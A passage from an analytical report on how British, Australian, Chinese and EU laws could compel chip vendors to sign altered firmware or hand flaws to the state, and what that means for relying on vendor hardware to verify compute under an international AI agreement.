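The government's attempt to keep the notice secret failed nine months later. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) heard the argument on 17 September in three parts. The public could attend the first, the campaign groups had to leave for the second, and Apple also had to leave for the third, where a lawyer appointed by the tribunal argued for the excluded parties. On 19 November, the judges ruled that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice" (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). They remarked that "anyone with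 even a passing interest" already knew this (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*).

The government has still not published what the notice requires. The tribunal has not considered whether the notice is lawful, and the parties are aiming for a hearing on that question in the first half of 2027. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reported that, on 21 November, Apple's customers outside Britain could still switch on Advanced Data Protection.

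Nothing public suggests that either notice required Apple to sign altered firmware. The dispute is about who holds the keys to data on Apple's servers, and Apple could respond by no longer offering a feature. But Apple said it could not turn the feature off for people in Britain who already used it, because the keys were on their devices. To read their data without their cooperation, Apple would have needed to send their devices software that extracted the keys. That would have been compelled signing, much like the FBI's demand in 2016 but possibly for many devices at once.

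The November ruling may not help a less famous company much. The notice's existence came out after press leaks, public remarks by American officials and almost two years of litigation by one of the world's richest companies. If nobody had leaked the first order, the government could have argued much more convincingly that confirming its existence would do harm.

### Verification hardware from allied suppliers

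A state that distrusts American chip vendors might prefer verification hardware from a smaller country. Britain and Australia would not be neutral choices for China, since both share intelligence closely with the United States. The Australian Act also lets agencies use compulsory notices to help enforce another country's criminal law, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least three years. An American investigation could therefore lead to an Australian notice, which Australian law would bar the company from disclosing.

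Buying from an American vendor does not avoid these laws either. Australia's law covers foreign companies that sell chips there, and Britain's can bind foreign companies that count as operators. A relying state therefore has to consider every country with power over the vendor. If the state made it a crime to install unapproved firmware on its territory, Australia's defence for conflicts with foreign law could give it some protection. The vendor would then have a reason to refuse work inside that state, but not to refuse to sign the firmware elsewhere.

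Allies also have reason to be cautious with each other. Senator Ron Wyden and Congressman Warren Davidson told the British tribunal that the Home Office had allowed Apple to brief the US Attorney General, the Vice President and their staff, but had forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress. If a British notice affected monitoring devices in American data centres, the legislators who had approved the agreement might not be allowed to hear about the notice. In the Apple case, US officials already knew enough from the press to object. They reportedly got the demand narrowed through political pressure, which a rival state might not be able to apply.

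Like the American powers, these notices are more likely to lead to leaked data than to a falsified report. British notices exist to support warrants and other powers for obtaining information, and Australian agencies cannot use the concealment entry to demand false statements. But Australian agencies can give compulsory notices to safeguard national security, and that purpose is so broad that a state relying on a chip's reports could not rule out an order to interfere with them.

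A buyer could at least ask a vendor that sells in Australia to publish its exact number of Australian requests and notices every six months. If the vendor stopped publishing, or a count rose from zero to one, the buyer would know to examine recent firmware more closely. A vendor cannot lawfully give the same warning about a British capability notice without permission. Apple's customers were instead alerted when the company withdrew a security feature from the United Kingdom and would not explain why.

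## China's 2017 National Intelligence Law

China's National Intelligence Law obliges every organisation and citizen to help with intelligence work, but it doesn't mention firmware, backdoors or any other change to a product. It has only 32 short articles and omits most of the detail in Australian law, which lists the kinds of help that agencies can demand and specifies who signs a notice and how a company can object. Lawyers disagree about whether the state could use the Chinese law to make a vendor sign subverted firmware. Some think the answer matters little in practice, because a Chinese company could not refuse its government anyway. No public case shows a Chinese vendor signing subverted firmware under this law.

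### What the law requires

Foreign governments usually cite Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Under Article 7, every organisation and citizen must "support, assist, and cooperate with" the state's intelligence work, must do so "in accordance with law", and must keep any intelligence secrets they learn. That translation comes from the FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2020), the US telecoms regulator's order barring the use of a federal subsidy fund for equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask organisations and citizens for "necessary support, assistance and cooperation". Translators differ on whether the agencies may "request" or "require" this help, as the Chinese verb, *yaoqiu*, can mean either.

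The intelligence agencies belong to the state security ministry, the police and the military. Article 14 does not require them to seek approval from a judge or minister before making a request. It also sets no form or time limit for requests and does not list what an agency may ask for.

Article 8 requires intelligence work to respect human rights and the lawful rights and interests of individuals and organisations. Under Article 27, anyone may report officers who exceed their powers, and the authority that receives the complaint must investigate and reply. But nothing in the law suspends a request while a complaint is pending.

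Under Article 28, anyone who obstructs intelligence work may receive a warning or up to 15 days' detention, and the agency can recommend that their employer discipline them. Prosecutors can bring charges if the obstruction amounts to a crime. China's criminal code allows up to three years in prison for deliberately obstructing state security work when the consequences are serious. Article 29 sets similar penalties for leaking intelligence secrets. The law sets no fine for companies and leaves open whether simply refusing to help counts as obstruction. Because these penalties apply to individuals, the engineer who approves firmware for signing has more to fear from them than from Australia's fines, which a large company could pay.

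Other articles are more relevant to a vendor's signing process. Article 16 lets officers with the right documents enter restricted premises and inspect or take relevant files, materials and articles. These could include a list of unpatched flaws and possibly the hardware module that holds the signing key. Article 17 lets them requisition communications equipment and buildings and install their own equipment on the premises, as long as they restore everything afterwards. The power to install equipment is the closest the law comes to altering a product, but it applies to a company's premises, not the goods it has sold. Article 18 lets agencies ask customs officers to waive inspections, which could help devices tampered with on their way abroad avoid detection.

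Article 12 allows intelligence agencies to form "cooperative relations" with companies and entrust work to them. Like Australia's voluntary requests, this may matter more in practice than the compulsory powers, because the agencies do not need to compel a willing vendor.

### Technical help under other Chinese laws

China's National Security Law of 2015 imposes an equally vague duty. WireScreen, a company that supplies data on Chinese businesses, summarises it as giving state security agencies "necessary support and assistance". The Cybersecurity Law and the Counter-Terrorism Law are more specific about technology.

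The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, mainly to add provisions on AI, and the changes took effect in January 2026. Article 30 requires "network operators" to give the police and state security agencies technical support for national security work and criminal investigations, according to *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Network operators are those who own or manage networks or provide services over them, which would include Huawei's cloud business. The original 2016 version set a maximum fine of 500,000 yuan, about $74,000, for operators that refused.

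A company that only sells chips fits better under Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law, which bans providers of network products from installing malicious programs. It also requires them to fix flaws and report them to the authorities, a duty that China's 2021 vulnerability-reporting rules spell out. This is the only law discussed here that directly mentions altering a product, and it forbids it. Article 24 does not define a malicious program or specify whether the ban still applies when a state agency has asked for the program. The law also covers only networks in mainland China, so neither the duty to help nor the ban on malicious programs clearly applies to chips in a foreign data centre.

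The Counter-Terrorism Law of 2015 requires telecoms operators and internet service providers to supply technical interfaces, decryption and other technical support to agencies that are preventing or investigating terrorism. A company without a suitable interface might have to build one, but the law does not mention changes to a product. An early draft would also have required companies to design interfaces into their systems in advance and submit their encryption schemes for review. The legislature dropped these requirements after foreign governments and companies objected.

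### Whether Chinese law allows an order for a backdoor

Huawei, which makes telecoms equipment and designs AI chips, commissioned a legal opinion from the Beijing law firm Zhong Lun and gave it to the FCC in May 2018 (Yang, *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, 2019). Zhong Lun argued that no Chinese law lets the authorities order a company to put backdoors in telecoms equipment. It added that intelligence officers must respect a company's legitimate interests, and that Huawei's foreign subsidiaries and their staff are outside the law's territorial jurisdiction.

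Other Chinese laws give this reading some support. Article 7 requires help "in accordance with law", which can mean help that another statute describes. When legislators wanted decryption from internet companies, they wrote that into the Counter-Terrorism Law. They also considered requiring companies to design in access, but dropped that duty. It would be odd if a general clause two years later had implicitly restored it for every company in China. Judge Orenstein reasoned similarly when he refused to let the US government use the All Writs Act to obtain a power that Congress had declined to grant.

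Huawei's representatives sometimes claimed more than this argument supports. News Nation's *Not bound by Chinese spy laws, Huawei tells UK Parliament* reports that John Suffolk, the company's cybersecurity chief, told a British parliamentary committee that no Chinese law obliged Huawei to work with the government on "anything whatsoever". But three months earlier Zhang Yesui, a Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, had acknowledged that organisations must assist national intelligence work. Lester Ross, a partner at an American law firm in Beijing, told Yang that it was "disingenuous" to stress that the law does not use the word "backdoor", because this did not address how Huawei must cooperate. Zhong Lun replied that the law does not compel "malicious activities".

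Huawei often mentioned that the London firm Clifford Chance had reviewed Zhong Lun's opinion. Clifford Chance called it "a sound analysis" but added that it was not authorised to advise on Chinese law. *Lawfare by proxy*, an article by the Czech China research project Sinopsis, reports that the review carried a disclaimer telling readers not to treat it as a legal opinion. The article also notes that one of the lawyers who wrote Zhong Lun's opinion belongs to the Communist Party, and that Chinese lawyers who openly challenge the Party risk disbarment and prison. This makes the opinion a weaker guide to what would happen to a company that refused, but it does not show that Zhong Lun misread the statutes. Jacques deLisle, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, largely agreed with Huawei's position.

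Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, found the opinion misleading, partly because it left out what provincial and local governments might demand. His main objection was that the law does not constrain the state. The blog post *Huawei* (2019) quotes him as saying that the government can apply "a whole variety of pressures" well beyond criminal prosecution. He told Reynolds, in *US Legal Expert*, that Chinese courts "are an arm of the state". If no court will stop the security services, a company gains little by showing that they have exceeded their powers.

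Huawei answered in November 2019 with another commissioned paper, which Reynolds summarises. It argued that a company ordered to install spyware could sue the government under China's administrative litigation law, and cited a public directory of millions of cases in which companies had challenged official decisions. Those cases show that Chinese companies do take officials to court, but disputes over licences or land seizures reveal little about a dispute with the Ministry of State Security. The Supreme People's Court has told judges not to accept administrative lawsuits over acts that criminal procedure law authorises the police and state security to carry out. Zhong Lun's own guide for foreign companies, *Navigating China's National Security Compliance*, explains that the state security agencies have both administrative and criminal investigation powers. An officer who expected a lawsuit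 could therefore try to present the demand as part of a criminal investigation.

The FCC sided with Clarke. It quoted the president of the Supreme People's Court, Zhou Qiang, who had told judges to resist Western ideas of judicial independence, and noted that judges must support the Party's leadership to be appointed. It also reported that Huawei's own expert had conceded that his opinion did not address political realities. Because the FCC was justifying a decision about subsidies, it needed to show only a serious risk, not that China had ever given Huawei such an order.

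Jeremy Daum, a Yale legal scholar who founded the website China Law Translate, argues that foreign critics misread the law and that pressure on companies does not depend on it. Article 7 appears among the law's general principles, and the State Security Law of 1993 already required citizens and organisations to assist state security work. Gu Bin, a Beijing academic, also called Article 7 "often misunderstood", but concluded that Western fears were overblown, according to *The Real Danger of China's National Intelligence Law* (2019). Daum's argument is less reassuring, because if the pressure comes from the Party's power over companies, neither a narrow reading of Article 7 nor its repeal would protect a vendor.

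Several writers who are much more suspicious of Huawei agree with Daum about where the pressure comes from. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a briefing for Sweden's National Knowledge Centre on China, attributes the difficulty of refusing to basic power relations and custom rather than to any statute. Sinopsis thinks Western officials cite the law because it is easier than explaining China's political system or revealing classified incidents. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* likewise treats the law as codifying existing practice.

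Clarke and Daum therefore agree that a vendor could not rely on the law's text for protection, which is the point that matters most to a foreign buyer. Zhong Lun's reading would change the buyer's position only if a company could act on it, and nobody has publicly tried. A partner at a Chinese law firm told Yang that "China does not have such a litigation path". Zhong Lun's spokesperson said that such cases are rare and that the lack of published precedent was normal.

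A documented case of a company refusing to alter its firmware would be the best evidence. If a court or the ministry accepted that an agency had no power to demand the change, Zhong Lun's account would look much stronger. A detention under Article 28 would suggest that the statute matters and that refusing counts as obstruction. If the company instead lost a state contract or its founder faced an unrelated corruption inquiry, Clarke and Daum would be right that the pressure comes from outside this law. Evidence from before 2017 also helps, because if companies were already cooperating to the same extent, as the little public evidence suggests, the new law cannot be the cause.

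### Documented cooperation and alleged backdoors

In the clearest case, a Chinese court sentenced the journalist Shi Tao to ten years in prison in 2005 after Yahoo, an American company, gave the authorities information about his emails. Yahoo did not alter any product, and the case came twelve years before the National Intelligence Law. Yang found no public example of a company refusing such a request except by leaving China.

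Wan Runnan founded one of China's leading computer companies in the 1980s. Schneier on Security's *Huawei and Chinese Surveillance* (2025) reproduces a passage from the book *House of Huawei* in which he recalls a dinner late in that decade. Local officials told him that the Ministry of State Security would place agents in his company and that he should treat them as ordinary employees. Wan fled China in 1989 after supporting the pro-democracy protests and told the story decades later, so the account rests on one exile's memory. If his account is accurate, the state could place its own people among Wan's engineers and did not need the engineers to obey an order.

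The FCC raised the same possibility for Huawei. It quoted a 2012 congressional report warning that Chinese intelligence "need only recruit working-level technicians or managers". A vendor's leaders could then truthfully deny having received any order. The report described what China could do and did not establish that Huawei had breached anyone's security.

The alleged incident closest to a targeted firmware update dates from before the 2017 law and involves infiltration of a vendor, not an order to one. Bloomberg reported in December 2021 that a Huawei software update had carried malicious code into the network of an Australian telecoms company around 2012. Former officials briefed on the incident said the code copied communications, sent them to China and deleted itself after a few days. They also said Chinese intelligence had recruited Huawei technicians who maintained the equipment. Bloomberg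 found no evidence that Huawei's senior leaders knew. Huawei denied the report, and no government has published the evidence.

In 2020, American officials alleged that Huawei could secretly enter mobile networks through the interfaces that carriers build for lawful wiretaps. According to Techdirt's *US Takes Baby Steps Toward Providing Actual Public Evidence Of Huawei Spying* (2020), they said they had known about this since 2009 but declined to say whether they had seen Huawei use the access. Huawei replied in its *Media Statement Regarding WSJ "Backdoor" Story* that only carriers and regulators operate these interfaces, and that it could not get past a carrier's controls undetected. Outsiders can't tell who is right without the underlying intelligence. The officials alleged only that Huawei had access, not that it had altered firmware or received an order from Beijing.

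British inspectors could examine Huawei's products more closely than most because Huawei gave them source code to review at a dedicated centre in Britain. In March 2019, the centre's oversight board reported "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering but did not attribute them to interference by the Chinese state, according to Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei Vulnerabilities* (2019). This is evidence in Huawei's favour, but the inspectors had struggled to confirm that the code they read was the code running in Britain's networks. A deliberate flaw would also be easy to overlook among many accidental ones. An expert witness told the British parliament's Science and Technology Committee that a system's designer is always best placed to know where such weaknesses are.

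There is public evidence that companies in China hand over data, and weaker evidence that intelligence officers work inside them. The idea that China might order a company to sign subverted firmware is still an inference from the state's power over companies and its record of espionage. It seems reasonable to plan for such an order, but nobody outside China knows whether the state has ever issued one, or how often.

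### Staff and subsidiaries in China and abroad

The 2017 law does not define "organisation". A draft from May 2017 listed state bodies, the military, political parties, social organisations and companies, but the final version uses only the general word. Carlsson believes the drafters wanted to cover every kind of organisation. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, thought they had softened the draft and made it less explicit about whom it binds. Carlsson's reading fits the words better, since a general term covers more than a list, but Tanner may be right that the drafters wanted to cause less alarm.

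According to Carlsson, the law covers a foreign company's unit in China but not its parent abroad. An American chip vendor's Chinese subsidiary would have to help, but its head office in California would not. This limit protects the vendor's signing key only if the key and the authority to use it stay outside China. If engineers in Shanghai can submit firmware for signing, people under Chinese jurisdiction are part of the signing process.

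Those engineers may be more exposed than their employer. ODNI's *Safeguarding Our Future*, a 2023 bulletin from America's counterintelligence centre, warned that the law may force Chinese employees of US companies to assist intelligence work. Tanner expected the new risks to fall especially on foreigners' Chinese partners and co-workers. An employee who told the head office about a request would risk the penalties for leaking secrets. The bulletin was a general warning and gave no example of this happening.

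For Chinese corporate groups, the dispute is over whether the law covers foreign subsidiaries. Zhong Lun's view that they are outside its jurisdiction has some official support, since Zhang, the vice-minister, said that China asks its companies to obey local laws abroad. But Article 10 tells the agencies to work both "at home and abroad", and The Strategist's *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws*, from an Australian think tank, concluded that the duty to take part applies regardless of borders. Clarke told Reynolds that the legal question hardly matters, because the authorities can instruct the parent, which controls the subsidiary. He is right about firmware, because a parent that signs it in Shenzhen can change it without a subsidiary in Warsaw knowing.

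Hawes, a law professor at the University of Technology Sydney, makes the best case for Huawei's independence in *Huawei*. He argues that its senior managers control it and that private companies largely use their internal Party committees for their own commercial purposes. The FCC thought that the state treated Huawei like one of its own enterprises, pointing to subsidies and to the labour union that holds almost all of Huawei's shares. Hawes may well be right about who sets Huawei's business strategy. But Apple and Yahoo were also private companies run by their own managers, and they still faced government demands, which a company's independence helps it resist only if it can bear the consequences of refusing.

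### Relying on Chinese-made verification hardware

Under an agreement on AI, the United States would want to know what Chinese data centres were doing. If those data centres ran Chinese chips, the United States would depend on reports from hardware whose maker and operator were both subject to the Chinese government. China could falsify those reports without a law that applied abroad, because the vendor would sign firmware that underreported the amount of computing and the operator would install it.

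It is doubtful whether the National Intelligence Law covers such a request. Article 11 describes the agencies' task as collecting and handling information about foreign-linked activities that endanger China's security and interests. A Chinese vendor could argue that deceiving treaty inspectors is not intelligence work, just as an American company could argue that a false report is not an "acquisition" under FISA. The Chinese vendor would probably have to make its argument to the agency that made the request, whereas the American company could go to a judge, even if the public learned of the case years later or not at all.

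The United States could learn little from a Chinese company's public statements about whether it had received a government request. In January 2019, the Huawei executive Ryan Ding told the British parliament that the company had never received a request for a backdoor and would "categorically refuse" one, according to Computer Weekly's *Huawei We are not spying on the UK*. He may have been telling the truth, but Article 7 obliges a company to keep intelligence secrets, so Huawei would have had to say much the same if it had received a request and complied.

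Contracts have a similar weakness. Huawei has offered to sign "no-spy" agreements with countries that banned its equipment. *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that Huawei would break Chinese law if it refused an intelligence agency's demand, even if it had signed such an agreement. Zhong Lun's reading of the law would allow Huawei to keep its promise, but its customers could not verify that it had.

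A Chinese vendor also lacks the quieter ways of warning customers that some companies elsewhere have had. Apple withdrew a security feature from Britain, and Google closed its Chinese search engine in 2010 after pressure to censor results. The FCC doubted that a company headquartered in China could leave in the same way. Such a company would also be unlikely to publish how many demands it had received, as companies in Australia are allowed to do. Other states probably could not tell whether the vendor had refused a request, obeyed one or never received any.

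China could offer to narrow Article 7 or to add a treaty clause that forbids orders to vendors. Such a clause would at least make compelled signing a breach of the agreement, with diplomatic consequences if anyone proved it. But if Daum and Carlsson are right about where the pressure comes from, changing the statute would not remove it. The Americans would also still have to detect a breach by examining the chips and firmware.

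## China's 2021 vulnerability-reporting rules

China's Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities, in force since September 2021, require companies to tell the industry ministry about a newly found flaw in their products within two days, often before a patch exists. The regulations do not compel anyone to sign firmware, but a state that knows about a serious enough flaw may be able to alter a device without the signing key. Unlike the vague duty to assist intelligence work in the 2017 law, the reporting duty has a deadline and a standard form, and it applies without any agency choosing a target or issuing an order.

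### What a company must report

*Dragon Tails* (Scott, Bracket and colleagues, 2022), a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reprints the regulation's 16 articles in machine translation. The regulation binds three groups within China: providers of network products, network operators, and anyone who looks for or publishes security flaws. It does not define network products, but they include hardware, so AI chips and network cards probably count. Garrigues, a Spanish law firm, points out that network operators include most companies with an office network.

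Under Article 7, a provider that learns of a flaw in its product must:

1. verify the flaw immediately, assess the possible harm, and notify the maker of the component if the flaw is in a part that the provider bought in;
2. within two days, send the ministry the product's name, model and version, with the flaw's technical characteristics, its likely harm and how widely it applies;
3. repair the flaw promptly, and warn affected users if they need to upgrade their software or firmware.

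The ministry's reporting platform sends the information simultaneously to a police centre and CNCERT, China's national computer emergency response team. Dakota Cary, who studies Chinese hacking, obtained a copy of the reporting form. He told The Record (*Vulnerability laws create ‘bug bounties with Chinese characteristics’*) that the form asks how to trigger the flaw and lets the sender upload proof-of-concept code, a working demonstration of an attack. The upload is optional, but a precise description of the trigger alone saves an attacker much of the work.

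Article 8 requires network operators to fix flaws in their own systems but does not require them to report the flaws to the ministry. A Chinese data centre that found a flaw in an American chip would therefore have no clear duty to report it. A Chinese server maker that used the chip probably would, because a flaw in the chip is also a flaw in its servers. The ministry could thus learn about flaws in an American vendor's firmware from the vendor's customers, even if the vendor had no staff in China.

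### Limits on publication, and penalties

Under Article 9, people who find a flaw may not publish it before the vendor offers a fix, unless they consult the vendor and the ministries agree. They may not exaggerate the flaw's severity or release tools for exploiting it. During major national events, they need the police ministry's consent to publish anything about flaws. They also may not give unpublished details to any foreign organisation or person except the product's vendor.

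In *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits*, Schneier (2021) thought this last rule only blocked the trade in hacking tools, since researchers could still warn foreign vendors. The text does allow such warnings, but if the vendor does business in China, a warning may start the vendor's own two-day deadline for reporting to the ministry, which would then receive the details anyway.

Penalties come from the Cybersecurity Law, which China toughened in January 2026. According to CSET's translation, a company that fails to report a flaw first receives a warning and an order to comply. If it refuses, or if harm results, it is fined 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, and responsible managers can be fined up to 100,000 yuan. The new maximum of 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) applies only if the failure has exceptionally severe consequences, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions.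 A company can lose its business licence for publishing a flaw improperly, but the law does not list that penalty for failing to report one. A large chip vendor could easily pay any of these fines, so it would probably worry more about its standing with Chinese regulators.

### The window of exposure

Suppose an engineer in a chip vendor's Shanghai office finds a flaw that is more useful to attackers than most, in which a malformed firmware file can make the chip run code before it finishes checking the signature. Anyone able to send the chip such a file could load their own firmware without the vendor's key, much as the FBI once did on the iPhone 4.

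| Day | Event | Who knows about the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The engineer finds the flaw | The vendor |
| 2 | The vendor reports it to the ministry, whose platform informs the police and CNCERT | The vendor and Chinese authorities |
| 9 | The vendor releases a signed patch | Everyone |
| 39 | The data centre installs the patch | Everyone, but the flaw no longer works on these chips |

The gap of nine days before the patch is an industry figure for 2018–2019 from the security company Mandiant, and the 30 days before installation are an assumption. If the vendor reports the flaw on day R, releases the patch on day P, and the operator installs it on day I, then

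window of exposure = I − R = 39 − 2 = 37 days

head start = P − R = 9 − 2 = 7 days.

During the head start, Chinese authorities know about the flaw and customers cannot fix it. Repairing firmware for a complicated chip could take much longer. Google's researchers normally give vendors 90 days before publishing a flaw. If a vendor released a patch on day 90 and customers installed it on day 120, the head start would be 88 days and the window 118 days.

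The regulation gives the state only a head start. Once the patch is out, any skilled attacker can find the flaw by comparing the old and new firmware, but a state that has known about it since day 2 may already have a working attack. The patch also may not remove what an attacker has already installed.

A data centre that wants to cheat on an agreement can keep the window open by delaying the update. Attestation would normally show that its chips were running old firmware, so the relying state could set a deadline for installing patches. But a chip subverted during the window might falsely report the new version.

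### How flaw reports could reach Chinese intelligence

Cary and Del Rosso's *Sleight of hand* (2023), also written for the Atlantic Council, gives the fullest account of where the reports go. They pieced it together from the regulation, archived Chinese government websites, a database charter, CNCERT's annual report, procurement records and membership lists for four of the industry ministry's five specialised databases. They could not access the system itself, which is open only during the day and only to Chinese citizens with a local phone number.

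Researchers trace reported flaws through CNCERT, which has its own flaw database and shares the contents with partner organisations. They identify one partner, a Beijing testing centre, as a local office of the Ministry of State Security's 13th Bureau. Other partners include Beijing Topsec, a military contractor linked to the hacking of the American insurer Anthem, and a university centre that studies advanced hacking.

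| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The industry ministry passes reports to CNCERT | Documented in Article 7 of the regulation |
| CNCERT's database shares flaw data with partners | Documented in the database's charter |
| One partner belongs to the Ministry of State Security | Partnership documented; the tie to the ministry rests on other researchers' work |
| Partners receive the reports that companies must file, before a patch exists | Inferred from the links above |
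| State hackers use those reports | Inferred from the partners' other work and past behaviour |

Cary and Del Rosso argue that organisations with ties to hacking "would be negligent" if they did not use this access. That is a reasonable guess about any intelligence agency, but it does not show that any has done so. They also cite a 2022 report in which Microsoft judged that the regulation had "likely" led Chinese state hackers to use more zero-days (flaws that have no patch yet). They acknowledge that this judgement rested on less than a year of data.

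Article 32 of the Cybersecurity Law seems to forbid such use, because it allows government departments to use information from their cybersecurity work only to protect cybersecurity. However, officials who break this rule face only internal discipline, and an agency could argue that hacking foreign networks helps protect Chinese ones.

The Ministry of State Security has its own flaw database, and Article 10 of the regulation encourages people to report flaws there too. Companies that join as technical partners must supply flaws every year. From these quotas, Cary and Del Rosso calculated that the 151 partners in 2023 had to provide at least 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical, and employ at least 1,190 researchers. These figures are contractual minimums, not counts of what the ministry received. Chinese intelligence would therefore have a large supply of flaws even without the 2021 regulation,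 though it would be less likely to learn what foreign vendors find in their own products.

Earlier evidence suggests that the ministry exploits the flaws it receives. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found that the ministry's database published the most dangerous flaws much later than other flaws, and that Chinese hackers had used one of them during the delay. The Strategist's *China’s vulnerability disclosure regulations put state security first* describes a similar case from a Chinese hacking competition in 2018. The winning attack, which targeted Apple's software, was used for espionage almost from its discovery until Apple issued a fix.

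The industry ministry's database for industrial control systems lists a handful of foreign companies that also report flaws in their own products. One told Cary and Del Rosso that it received no reports in return about flaws others had found in its products, while reports from Chinese researchers fell sharply. Cary later said that the company's local branch had decided to comply. He doubted that firms as important as Microsoft or Apple complied fully, but said he had no inside knowledge.

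CNCERT's database published a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso infer that the industry ministry was not passing reports on to vendors, because the database would have published the flaws once patches appeared. Other possible explanations are that researchers reported fewer flaws or that vendors were slow to patch them. Whichever explanation is right, the regulation did not visibly help get these systems repaired.

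### What Chinese researchers told foreign vendors

Chinese researchers used to find a large share of the flaws in Western software. Scott and colleagues tested whether the regulation had stopped them from reporting flaws to foreign vendors. They collected public acknowledgements, in which a vendor credits whoever reported a flaw, from Apple (14,740 entries), Microsoft (4,355), the Linux company Red Hat (3,307), VMware (1,363) and F5 (335). They looked for changes after July 2020, when a draft of the reporting duty reportedly first appeared, and after the regulation was published and took effect in 2021.

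Only Microsoft's data showed a marked drop at any of these dates. Its credits to Chinese organisations fell from 59 in June 2020 to 11 in July, and then averaged 11 a month. A statistical model based on earlier trends and credits to other countries predicted 27 a month, with a 95% interval of 21 to 34.

However, most of the drop came from one Chinese security firm, Qihoo 360, which had 691 of the 1,090 Chinese credits before July 2020 and only 11 of the 230 afterwards. The US Commerce Department had put Qihoo on a trade blacklist on 5 June 2020. Scott and colleagues conclude that the American sanction explains the fall better than the Chinese draft does. Credits without a named company or country rose by a similar amount for about five months, so Microsoft may have continued to fix Qihoo's earlier findings without naming the company.

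The study therefore does not show that the regulation silenced Chinese researchers, although its data ended too soon to rule out a slower effect. It also could not measure how much the ministry learned, because a researcher can report the same flaw to both Microsoft and the Chinese government.

One incident shows that Chinese officials care about being told early. On 24 November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, a researcher at the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud, privately reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a free software component that many programs use to keep records, to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains it. About two weeks later he warned the foundation that people were discussing the flaw online. He had acted correctly by the field's usual standards. In December China's industry ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently because the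 company had not told the ministry promptly.

The ministry may not have been enforcing the regulation. A source told Scott and colleagues that the ministry had more likely relied on a clause in the partnership contract. The suspension was mild compared with the $2.8 billion antitrust fine that Alibaba had received that April. But other companies could easily conclude that they should tell the ministry about a vulnerability at least as soon as they tell the vendor. In 2022 Scott and colleagues knew of no other possible case of enforcement.

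### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*China's Zero-Day Pipeline*, a report by Recorded Future, counts twelve zero-days that Chinese hackers used in 2023 and five in 2024. The company linked ten of the 104 zero-days it had identified worldwide by late 2025 to China. It also reported that Chinese organisations were disclosing fewer flaws publicly and that hacking competitions had become more secretive. It inferred from this that China is probably stockpiling flaws for a future crisis.

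This may be true, but the numbers are weak evidence either way. Microsoft attributed a rise in Chinese zero-day use to the regulation, and Recorded Future now treats a fall as a sign that the system is working. Stockpiling could explain the fall, but so could better concealment or a preference for older flaws that many organisations have not patched. Recorded Future also notes that analysts may be detecting less of the activity.

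Microsoft has restricted what it shares about software flaws because of reporting laws like China's. It gives security companies early details of flaws so that they can prepare protections, and at least a dozen Chinese companies belonged to this programme. They used to receive the details at least 24 hours before Microsoft released a patch. In July 2025 hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software on a large scale, and Microsoft investigated whether someone in the programme had leaked them. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reports that Microsoft then limited access for members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government. These members now receive a general written description instead of proof-of-concept code, according to Paganini's *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with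 China* (2025).

Microsoft did not establish that the regulation caused a leak. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025) reports that a Microsoft spokesperson mentioned "multiple working theories on the cause" and that the Chinese embassy in Washington was not familiar with the suspected leak. An employee of a member company could have passed the details to hackers without involving any ministry. The change still matters as a precedent because Microsoft treated the legal duty itself as a reason to share less.

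The regulation remains in force in 2026. In *Cybersecurity 2026*, Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) of the Chinese law firm Fangda Partners list it among China's main cybersecurity rules. No one has publicly traced a particular flaw from a company's mandatory report to an attack by Chinese state hackers.

### The case for early reporting

China had good reasons to want flaws fixed faster. The Strategist cites a 2015 survey in which Qihoo found flaws in 43.9% of more than two million websites. Owners fixed only 4.7% of the flaws after Qihoo notified them. The regulation legally required vendors to fix flaws and gave the authorities a way to notice if they didn't. The industry ministry also runs a team that helps mobile app makers fix their products.

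Cary and Del Rosso criticize the system but acknowledge that security companies could use early reports to write rules that detect attacks before a patch exists. They could not confirm that Chinese companies have access to the reports. Other governments also keep some flaws secret for their own use. The United States decides case by case whether to tell vendors about serious flaws that its agencies find, but it does not require companies to hand over the flaws they discover.

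The regulation only partly supports this defence. It gives companies two days to report a flaw but sets no number of days for fixing it. The government could have asked for just enough detail to check that a repair was under way, but it uses the reporting form to ask how to trigger the flaw. Figures showing that Chinese vendors have patched faster since 2021 would make the defence much stronger, but Cary and Del Rosso found no data on how long patching takes in China.

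### The EU's reporting duty

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, also requires manufacturers to report flaws to public authorities, starting on 11 September 2026. The Act covers most hardware and software sold in the EU, wherever the maker is based, but not products made exclusively for defence or national security.

The main difference is that the EU Act requires a manufacturer to report a flaw only if there is reliable evidence that an attacker has already exploited it. In the Shanghai example, the vendor would not have to report anything to the EU on day 2, because nobody had attacked the chip. If an attack came to light on day 5, the vendor would have to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours of learning about it. A final report would be due within 14 days after a fix became available.

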